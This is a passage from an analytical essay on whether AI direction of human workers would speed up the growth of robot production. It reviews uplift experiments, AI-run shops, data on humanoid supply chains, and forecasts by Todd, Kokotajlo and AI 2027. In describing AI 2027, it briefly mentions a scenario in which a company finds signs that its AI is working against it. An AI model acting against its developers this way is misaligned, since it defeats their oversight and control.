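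Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming without a team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On average, the model took under 10 minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not retrieve the ball, which people using a hand controller managed after some practice.

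The sequel suggests that better AI will speed up the thinking in a job far more than the physical work. Suppose a repair takes an hour, and the mechanic spends half of it working out what is wrong. An AI that diagnosed the fault instantly would cut the job to 30 minutes and double the mechanic's output. If diagnosis normally took only ten minutes of the hour, the same AI would cut the job to 50 minutes and raise output by 20%. A more intelligent AI could improve on that only by shortening the physical part, for example with a method that needs fewer steps.

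In a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, through eight weeks of hands-on laboratory tasks without human guidance. They randomly gave 77 of them leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The main measure, completion of the core sequence of tasks, showed no sign of a benefit. Four people with the models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

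With so few completions, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small harm, no effect and a doubling. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps, and on one task they succeeded about six days earlier.

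The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required more analysis. Participants who used them placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right items. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a job can be more useful than reading how to do it.

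Language models made a larger difference when the work was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, which is somewhat higher than the ratio of accuracies. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the gap between 3.5 and 1.4 is not a clean measure of how much less the models help with manual work, but it is consistent with the robot experiments.

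### AI systems that manage staff

In these tests people asked the AI for help when they wanted it. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has instead put AI agents in charge of businesses. One agent, Luna, manages Andon Market, a shop that opened in April 2026 with human employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own policy, and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna had issued repeated warnings, that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal, and that such agents have trouble acting unless prompted.

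The shop may not be a serious attempt at running a business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the startup. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local reporter's September account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, where business boomed, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

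Neither case helps much in estimating output per worker. A shop or café's revenue depends on its location, its stock and, in these cases, a good deal of publicity. Without a comparable business run by a human, those effects can't be separated from the quality of the AI's management. The cases do show that an AI can already have the authority to direct people and control a budget. It is still unknown whether an AI directs people better than an ordinary manager does.

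### Measured gains and assumed gains

The results below are not all in the same units, and only the first row measures physical output under randomized conditions.

| Case | Measure | Result | Nearest assumed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian textile plants, first year | Physical output | 1.09x | 3x, better-run firms |
| Indian textile plants, first year | Total factor productivity | 1.17x | 3x, better-run firms |
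| Indian textile plants, 2017 | Output per worker, inferred | 1.35x | 3x, better-run firms |
| NUMMI | Vehicles from the same labor force | Almost 2x, with a different car | 6x, workers and firms together |
| Project Fetch, people with Claude | Speed on tasks both teams completed | About 2x | 2x, better workers |
| Laboratory novices | Chance of success on a typical task | 1.4x (0.74–2.62) | 2x, better workers |

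Doubling workers' output looks attainable where people are new to the job and much of the difficulty is knowing what to do. The threefold gain for firms has less support. If AI direction produced both the 1.4-fold gain from the laboratory and the 1.35-fold gain from India, and the two multiplied, output per worker would rise to about 1.9 times its current level, compared with the 6 times that Davidson and Hadshar's factors imply.

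Defenders of the estimates could reply that none of these cases involved direction as good as that assumed in the estimates. The Indian consultants were at each plant for about half the month, and the laboratory novices had mid-2025 chatbots that could not watch them work. An AI as capable as a top human expert, with enough copies to follow every worker all day, might achieve far more. Parts of this reply can already be tested.

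Constant attention is the easiest part to test. At the treated plants in India, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices dropped between 2011 and 2017, and many of the others needed daily attention from management. For instance, six of the sixteen plants that began monitoring defects daily later stopped. An AI system would not leave for another job and could check defects every day at little cost, though Luna's forgotten policy shows that an AI manager can also lose track of its own rules. Researchers could repeat the Indian trial with AI agents in place of the consultants, and this time measure output for several years.

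Copying between firms can also be tested. In the Indian study, many practices spread between plants within a firm, but few spread from one firm to another. An AI provider with customers across an industry could pass a good method from one customer to the next within days if they allowed it. They might well refuse, since a better method is worth less to a firm once its competitors have it.

A third test would show whether better models improve people's manual work or only their planning. It would give similar novices the same physical job and vary only the AI that instructs them, from an older chatbot to the best current model with a live camera feed. Bad advice on materials partly held back the laboratory novices, and a better model could fix that. If results then stopped improving with better models, the remaining limit would probably be dexterity or practice.

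We can't tell from current experiments whether future AI will run factories better than any existing firm, or whether it will redesign a product and its production line together so that each unit needs far less work. NUMMI is weak evidence that joint redesign matters, because Toyota designed both the car and the way the plant built it. If AI did the same for robots, the gain could be larger than any in the table.

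Even then, slow adoption could limit what AI direction adds in the first few years. The Indian firms' directors were skeptical, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on once these worked. The 35% gain in output per worker is an estimate for 2017, about eight years after the consulting. NUMMI's gains came much faster, but Toyota had already proved its system in Japan, sent the first trainees there to learn it, and started with a plant that had been closed for two years. A company trying to expand robot production quickly would have to retrain its workers while the existing lines kept running.

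## How fast can robot production grow under ordinary human management?

To estimate how much AI direction would speed up robot production, we need a forecast of how fast production would grow without it. Denain and Rivière offer one. They imagine that robots suddenly become good enough for most manual jobs, while ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, since this would matter only once many capable robots were at work. The scenario is a little artificial, because an AI that could control such robots could presumably help manage a factory too. But all the growth in it comes from demand, money and human effort, so only growth beyond this forecast should be attributed to AI direction.

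### Robot production today

Growth varies enormously between types of robot. The last column converts each of Denain and Rivière's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of the production rate | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09x |
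| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3x |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2x |

Denain and Rivière put little weight on the humanoid trend, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They trust the quadruped trend more because companies already buy quadrupeds for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers have brought prices to over 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics.

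They calculate that if the trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These figures fit the doubling times only as running totals, not as yearly production. At the trend rate, companies would make about 73 million drones in 2031 alone.

The humanoid trend has roughly held in 2026. Counterpoint's count is the easiest to compare with the table because its 2025 total was also 16,000 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier (Counterpoint Research, 2026), a doubling time of about six months. Companies shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter alone (ПРАЙМ, *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч*, 2026).

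Growth may be slowing a little. The third-quarter figure is about 45% above the average quarter in the first half, a doubling time of roughly eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, but Denain and Rivière expected a similar slowdown. In their main scenario, the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when production reaches about 200,000 a year. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there would give about 230,000, so the industry is on or slightly ahead of their schedule.

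The third-quarter rise came from companies other than AgiBot, the market leader. AgiBot's share fell from 43% in the first half to 28.8%, so its shipments must have been about flat, at somewhat under 5,000 a quarter. UBTech's shipments rose from about 1,000 robots in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter. The totals that manufacturers report are still small. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by mid-August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

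Counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. The lowest, mentioned earlier, was 19,100. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that counted over 40,000 from China alone. At current growth, production doubles in six to eight months, so this disagreement hardly matters for a forecast to 2030.

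How buyers use the robots matters more. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of first-half shipments still went to entertainment, research and data collection, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. That is about 4,000 robots in half a year for the kind of work the forecasts cover. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, quotes UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. The surge in demand that Denain and Rivière imagine has therefore not begun.

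Newer data on industrial arms show slightly faster growth than the table does. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, and the stock grew 9% to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At those rates, installations double in just under seven years and the stock in eight. Nearly all of the growth in installations was in China, where they rose 20% to 354,000, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Subtracting China from the world total leaves about 246,000 installations elsewhere, the same as in 2024.

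### What happened when demand jumped before

Denain and Rivière estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up production, mainly by looking at wars. They compare annual growth in the production of various goods before and after a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in what buyers or governments want. The two right-hand columns are derived from their figures.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
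|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 months |

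They conclude that a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, a range that leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. For quadrupeds, the conversion to doubling times works like this:

1. Production that doubles every 10 months grows 2.3-fold in a year.
2. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.4 gives 3.2, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives about 5.
3. Production that grows 3.2-fold in a year doubles every 7 months, and at fivefold growth it doubles every 5 months.

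The published range is 5–8 months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, it is 10–16 months. Applying the same steps to each type separately gives about 8–20 months, with arms at the slow end.

Multiplying yearly growth by a fixed factor adds the same number of doublings per year to every product, between a half and just over one, however fast production was already growing. Production of robot arms would go from doubling every eight years to doubling every ten to twenty months, while humanoid production would speed up only modestly. I see no strong reason to expect a real shock to work this way, but six cases are too few to suggest a better rule.

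Denain and Rivière assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when humanoid production is 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Annual growth then rises from 2.5x to between 3.5x and 5.5x, and production reaches roughly 10–30 million a year after three years. Without the shock, production would keep doubling every nine months and reach about 3 million a year in the same time.

The top of that range looks too high to me, because no product in the table grew 5.5-fold a year, not even synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing. We could instead use the growth rates of the wartime industries. If production started at 200,000 humanoids a year, after three years it would reach 18 million a year at the growth rate of American tanks, 4.4 million at that of American fighters and 1.4 million at that of Soviet tanks.

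Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the comparisons are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have a much larger incentive to remove every obstacle. But wartime governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, while peacetime robot companies would have to outbid carmakers for the factories. Even with wartime urgency and massive government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry.

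### How long factories take

Existing factories can raise output somewhat, but production can't rise far above its trend until new ones open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in 8 months. Denain and Rivière consider it a good guide because assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid than most factory work is. They think a robot factory in China would take 6–9 months with unlimited funding, compared with the usual 10–12. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

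Converting an old car plant is the West's main way around this delay. A full refit of an American assembly plant can take 6–10 months, and Ford switched its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8–10 months. Tesla is now converting the former NUMMI plant in Fremont to make its Optimus humanoid, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026). Conversion saves little time in China, where a new plant can be built just as quickly.

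The Chinese figure matters most for now because Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (GDN Online, 2026). American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

### Which parts would run out

Denain and Rivière also divided the world's current annual output of each component by the number that one humanoid needs. Each result is the maximum number of humanoids that today's suppliers of that component could support in a year if they sold to nobody else.

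| Component | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The supply of cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not limit robot production. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made worldwide.

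Reducers, the gear units between motors and joints, run out first. Motors spin fast but with little force, so a reducer lowers the speed and raises the turning force enough to lift a heavy limb. Planetary reducers suit joints that bear a lot of weight, such as the hip. The world makes about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, often used in elbows, which is enough for 500,000 humanoids at four per robot.

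This ceiling is about 30 times production in 2025 but only about 8 times the production rate in the third quarter of 2026. If production kept doubling every eight months and reducer makers added no capacity, humanoid makers would reach the ceiling in the second half of 2028. They would run short of reducers earlier, because makers of industrial arms and other machines also buy them.

Reducer makers will expand. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as reasonable minimums based on current plans, enough for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. They think output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5–15 million a year. They point out that reducers need accuracy only in micrometers, compared with nanometers for computer chips, and don't require a clean room. Chinese suppliers have also been willing to accept low margins and invest heavily,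 as they did in solar panels and batteries. These are sensible reasons to expect fast growth, but they provide little basis for measuring how fast it could be. Thirtyfold growth in three years means more than tripling every year, which is slightly faster than American fighter production grew during World War II.

The design of the robots' hands could considerably change how many can be built. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorized joints) per hand, and if most companies copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. A reducer supply that could support 5–15 million simple humanoids would then support only about 2–5 million dexterous ones. This comparison is rough because finger reducers are much smaller and might come from different production lines. Many early jobs, such as warehouse work, also don't need dexterous hands, and the robotics company Physical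 Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers and better software.

### The range for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts to estimate the following production rates for the end of 2030, again assuming a demand shock at the end of 2027.

| Robot type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million a year | 5–10 million | Above 15 million, if things go unusually well |
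| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million, plausible but near the most that reducer supply could support |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion, which still looks hard |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparisons, mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. Drone production could increase sooner. Ukrainian drone production began in small workshops rather than conventional factories, and world production of first-person-view drones has since passed 2 million a year.

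The lowest humanoid range is no higher than the 3 million that the nine-month trend would give without a shock, so I think Denain and Rivière doubt the trend would last on its own. Market analysts doubt it too. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoid shipments by 2030, and the firm whose data appear in GDN Online expects about half a million. IDC's forecast implies shipments will double only about once a year from 2025 on.

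Such forecasts have recently been too low. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and in June to 50,000, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Still, Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million robots is 10 to 20 times half a million, and the entire difference comes from assuming that robots become much more useful. An AI-directed expansion that reached 10 million a year by 2030 would far exceed today's production, but it would only match what they think human managers could plausibly achieve.

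If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to 10 million humanoids a year over the three years, people would have built about 7.5 million by the end of 2030. The total would be lower if most of the growth came late.

### How many people it would take

Making 10 million humanoids a year would take surprisingly few workers, at least in the final assembly plants. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on RoboFab, the factory of the American company Agility Robotics:

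1. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that it will really manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.
2. At that density, 10 million robots need about 110 million square feet, which they equate to 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas.
3. A factory of that kind takes about 2,000 people to build, so building all 20 at once takes 40,000.
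4. Battery factories employ about as many people to run them as to build them, and car plants two to three times as many. That gives 40,000 to 120,000 operators.

Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so companies could train the operators while the builders were still at work.

Denain and Rivière's estimate of 40,000 to 120,000 operators, based on car plants, is probably too low, at least for the first years. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, which scales up by floor area to nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab's staffing would give a figure above their range and set it aside because larger factories are more efficient, but it is more than six times the top of the range. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, 40,000 operators can spend 8 hours on each robot and 120,000 can spend 24. RoboFab's planned staff would have about 170 hours per robot at the assumed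 output. A mature plant should need far fewer hours than a pioneering one, though perhaps not as few as 8.

The estimate also leaves out the people who make the parts. Denain and Rivière list 22 reducers per humanoid, so making 10 million humanoids a year would take 220 million reducers, roughly 13 times current world production. Making that many would require workers to build and staff new factories.

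Even 800,000 people would be fewer than one in a thousand of the world's manual workers, so a general labor shortage is unlikely to hold back the first large expansion. Some specialists, such as the technicians who set up precision machines, could still be scarce.

### Where AI direction could save time

The parts of the tenfold estimate that matter for raising production by 2030 are those in which AI direction shortens the work that human managers find slow. If AI coaching doubled the output of every assembly worker, a company that had planned to hire 120,000 operators could hire 60,000 instead. That would lower its costs, but its factories wouldn't open any sooner and it would have no more reducers.

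Factory construction is one obvious place where better planning could save time. The fastest Chinese projects finish about three or four months sooner than normal ones, which gives some idea of how much. If production were doubling every six months, opening the first wave of factories three months early would make output about 40% higher at any later date. There is more time to save in the West, but planning would help less if the delays there come from permits and local politics.

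AI may be able to save more time on tooling than on construction. Denain and Rivière think setting up the production line matters more than putting up the building. Engineers have to install precision equipment, check that it holds its tolerances and work out each step of the process. AI systems could write the machine programs and test the layout in simulation before the equipment arrived, but the company would still have to wait for the machine tools.

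The largest potential gain is probably among suppliers. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a 10-fold expansion of reducer output would allow 5 million humanoids a year, and a 30-fold expansion would allow 15 million. No plausible gain on the assembly line comes close to that difference. An AI that planned the whole supply chain could get reducer makers to order gear-cutting machines when the robot companies broke ground, so that the parts were ready when the factories were. It could also redesign the robot to need fewer reducers, or make simple hands more useful through better control.

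Capacity figures describe a factory that works, so it is easy to overlook quality problems in early production. RoboFab has a target of 10,000 robots a year but currently makes roughly 150–500. Weak demand may explain much of the gap, but AgiBot told Global Times that designing a robot for mass production, setting up quality control and organizing long-term maintenance are entirely separate challenges from building a prototype. If AI direction raised the share of a new line's robots that pass inspection from, say, 60% to 90%, the factory would deliver 50% more robots from the same number of reducers.

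### Why robots can outgrow the rest of industry

Robot production can grow many times faster than total output because robots are such a small part of the economy. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market for industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion a year, less than 0.02% of a world economy of over $100 trillion. A country that badly wanted more robots could make many more of them by making less of something else.

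Suppose robots take up 0.1% of a country's factory capacity. If AI direction quadrupled the output of every factory and the mix of products stayed the same, the country would make 4 times as many robots. If productivity stayed the same but the country converted another 5% of its factory capacity to robots, it would make about 51 times as many robots and about 5% fewer other goods. Doing both would multiply robot production by about 200.

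American tank production more than quadrupled each year during World War II because the country converted car factories to make military vehicles, not because workers became four times as productive every year. Car plants look like good candidates for conversion again, since they make about as many vehicles per square foot as a humanoid factory would make robots. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* bases an estimate on converting them. The converted plants would also need a supply of robot parts. Companies that cut gears for car transmissions might be able to switch to making reducers, though they would have to meet tighter tolerances.

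Redirecting industry is also a one-time gain. A country that starts with 0.1% of its industrial capacity making robots can raise output at most a thousandfold this way, or about ten doublings. Consumers would barely notice the increase from 0.1% to 1%, but reaching 100% would end all other industrial production, and people would object to the shortages long before then. Once robots take up a noticeable share of industry, their production can keep growing quickly only if industry as a whole grows too.

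## How much faster do forecasters expect it to grow under AI direction?

Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, could scale up robot production 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. Kokotajlo guesses about five times faster. Both assume more capable AI than Davidson and Hadshar, whose estimate of a tenfold rise in output requires only AI as good as top human experts.

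"Faster" here means the same growth in less time, which is a much stronger claim than a one-time gain in output. If production would otherwise double every year, growing twice as fast means quadrupling every year, and growing ten times as fast means increasing about a thousandfold every year. A one-time tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year it would shorten a 17-year build-up to just under 14 years.

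### Converting the car industry

Todd's main calculation estimates how many robots the world's car industry could make if it switched over completely:

1. The industry makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg.
2. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight of material would make about 1.7 billion robots.
3. Todd assumes that half of this capacity is lost in the conversion, which leaves about 840 million robots a year. He rounds this up to a billion.

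The arithmetic is fine for an order-of-magnitude estimate. Todd gives no calculation for how long it would take, "perhaps in under five years", but points to the carmakers that switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during World War II. His five-year estimate doesn't include any help from AI.

Weight may be the wrong basis for estimating how many robots car plants could make. Todd's figures, which compare weight, imply that a plant could make about nine robots in place of each car. Denain and Rivière's figures, which compare floor area, imply only about one robot per car, or about 80 million a year from the same plants. Weight is useful for checking whether there would be enough steel and aluminum, but most of the time in a plant goes to fitting parts together, and nine robots have many more joints to assemble than one car.

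Readers of Todd's post raised similar objections. One pointed out that a robot has more motors and joints than a whole car, and another that its parts need more machine time. A third suggested counting each kilogram of robot as twice as much work as a kilogram of car. Todd agreed this was reasonable. It would lower his estimate to about 420 million a year. He also noted that lighter parts are apparently easier to make. These objections don't account for the shortage of specialized parts. By Denain and Rivière's figures, making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now.

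Todd also passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. The amount depends on the size of the battery. He puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kW, so a 2 kWh battery would run it for almost seven hours. A billion of those batteries would hold as much energy as about 33 million electric cars with 60 kWh batteries. That is less than carmakers would need to make all 90 million of their vehicles electric.

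Maintenance could be a bigger problem than Todd first thought. One reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles, 22 times what an average American drives in that time. If ordinary maintenance costs 10% of a car's price each year, a robot working those hours might cost 220% of its price each year to maintain, whereas Todd assumes 33%. At the reader's figure, a $10,000 robot would cost about $3 an hour to own and maintain, compared with Todd's estimate of under $1. That is still far below wages in rich countries, so people would probably still buy them. Finding enough repair technicians may be harder, though AI coaching could help a lot with that job.

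Todd expects a much slower build-up without converted car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, or about 17 years if production doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. Production has grown since he wrote, reaching a rate equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year in the third quarter of 2026, which is 14 doublings from a billion. Once the existing factories are all in use, Todd expects growth of at least 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained. At 30%, going from a billion robots a year to 10 billion would take almost nine years.

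Todd guesses that superintelligence would make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster. If this applies to the five-year conversion, reaching a billion robots a year would take between six months and two and a half years. The 17-year path would take between 1.7 and 8.5 years. He expects a speed-up because advanced AI would help manage factory construction and the first robots could build more factories around the clock. Only the AI management is AI direction of people, and he doesn't estimate how much each would contribute. In the discussion, however, he doubted that robot workers would make a huge difference at first, because there are already so many human ones. If he is right, most of the early speed-up would have to come from better direction.

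### Kokotajlo's fivefold speed-up

In a comment on Todd's post, Kokotajlo compared two scenarios in which production starts at 10,000 robots a year. In the first, people run everything, as they did in World War II, and believe that humanoid robots are the key to victory. Production grows about tenfold a year and reaches a billion after five years. In the second, superintelligence directs the whole process and governments waive red tape. Production grows a hundredfold in the first six months, to a million a year, and reaches a billion within about a year.

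Kokotajlo's forecast for human-run production assumes faster growth than his own evidence supports. From a quick look at the data, he thought that production of combat aircraft had grown tenfold over one or two years early in the war and then slowed to about one doubling a year. If robot production followed that pattern, with two years of tenfold growth and yearly doubling after that, it would reach a billion a year after 12 years rather than five. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot and that the wartime economy hadn't quite achieved it. None of the wartime industries that Denain and Rivière examined grew even fivefold a year.

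Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence would achieve the first hundredfold increase quickly because it would need much less experience on the job. Given the blueprints for current robots and two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, it might take a week to plan how to refit existing factories for slightly better robots. Carrying out the plan would take six months. Production would then have to increase a thousandfold in the next six months. By Todd's weight calculation, a billion robots a year is slightly more than all the world's car plants could make after conversion, so nearly every plant would have to convert within the year, or new factories would have to make up the difference.

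In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo explained where the factor of five comes from. The best people at transforming an industry seem much better than merely good ones, who are noticeably better than average. To him, this spread suggests that human ability isn't close to a physical limit, because the best people would then be bunched together just below it. His main example is Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX has moved several times faster than its rivals. If Musk is twice as fast as other leading industrialists, Kokotajlo reasons, superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. He guesses "maybe five", but says there is no actual data on this.

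The argument shows that typical managers leave a lot of room for improvement, but it is a much weaker way to measure how much. In his comment, Kokotajlo put SpaceX at roughly five times the speed of Blue Origin, another rocket company, but that compares an exceptional success with one slow rival. Rockets also involve a lot of new engineering, where better thinking saves the most time. Tesla, which Musk also runs, is a closer comparison for robots. In many years its car production more than doubled, and doubling in a year is about 2.6 times as fast, in doublings per year, as growing by 30%. This supports the idea that Musk is at least twice as fast as other managers, but Tesla started small, and it never came close to growing tenfold every year.

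Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, asked whether lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology would delay the build-up. He said they would, enormously, and that this was why it takes a whole year in his published scenario. The wartime economies faced similar obstacles and overcame them with time and effort, so he thinks the same speed-up should apply to overcoming them. He had also looked into claims that lithium or some other mineral would run short, and found nothing serious enough to change his overall forecast.

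Waiting for machine tools would still limit the gain. Suppose refitting a car plant takes eight months, including a two-month wait for tools. If superintelligence did everything else five times as fast, the refit would take 3.2 months, which is only 2.5 times as fast overall. To do better, it would have to avoid the wait, perhaps by finding used tools or by designing a robot that the existing machines could make. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would be good at finding such workarounds, and he regards about five times human speed as a lower bound when superintelligence is involved at every level. His upper bound is advanced nanotechnology, which wouldn't need car factories.

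### The robot build-up in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how such a build-up might happen. It has two endings, depending on whether a fictional American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is working against it.

In the ending where the company races on, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, with little regulation and AI as the central planner. High pay and company shares attract people who have lost their jobs to AI. The AI instructs them in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods or weapons, but most builds more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

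In the slowdown ending, the company starts buying 10% of American car plants in February 2028. Together these plants make about 100,000 cars a month, and the company expects to make 100,000 robots a month in them. That is one robot per car, the same ratio as in the floor-area estimate; Todd's estimate is nine. Forecasts in the scenario have total production reaching a million a month by mid-year, counting humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment. By May, an AI watches every factory worker through cameras and explains how to install each piece of equipment, while other copies of it call suppliers to track the parts. In June, factories run around the clock with newly recruited workers.

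Oddly, the slowdown ending reaches a million robots a month about half a year earlier than the race ending. A note in the scenario acknowledges that this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. It cites a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Musk had built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. According to the note, the projected growth would have been much faster if this remark had not been treated with great caution.

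A million robots a month is 12 million a year. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so this is the production rate about a year after superintelligence. In his comment on Todd's post, Kokotajlo expected a billion a year by the same point, about 80 times as many. The two forecasts count somewhat different machines, but that can't explain such a large gap.

The smaller number is easier to reconcile with past growth. Denain and Rivière expect production of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million in 2028 would be a 60-fold increase. People working at a fifth of the speed would need five years, with production growing 2.3-fold a year. If nearly all of the increase came in the second half of 2028, people would need about two and a half years, with production growing about fivefold a year. Wartime industries grew at rates close to both ends of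 this range, so *AI 2027* is roughly consistent with its own method of making wartime growth five times faster.

The idea of people working under AI instruction predates *AI 2027*. For a longer discussion of the phones and glasses, *AI 2027* refers readers to the researcher Carl Shulman's 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Todd also introduced his estimates as nothing too new for people who had followed Shulman for years.

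*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that Kokotajlo had since moved his median date for human-level general AI back to 2029. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan also caps growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on computing power. A later start doesn't by itself slow the build-up once it begins, and the cap would be pointless unless AI Futures Project expected faster growth without it.

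### Experience curves

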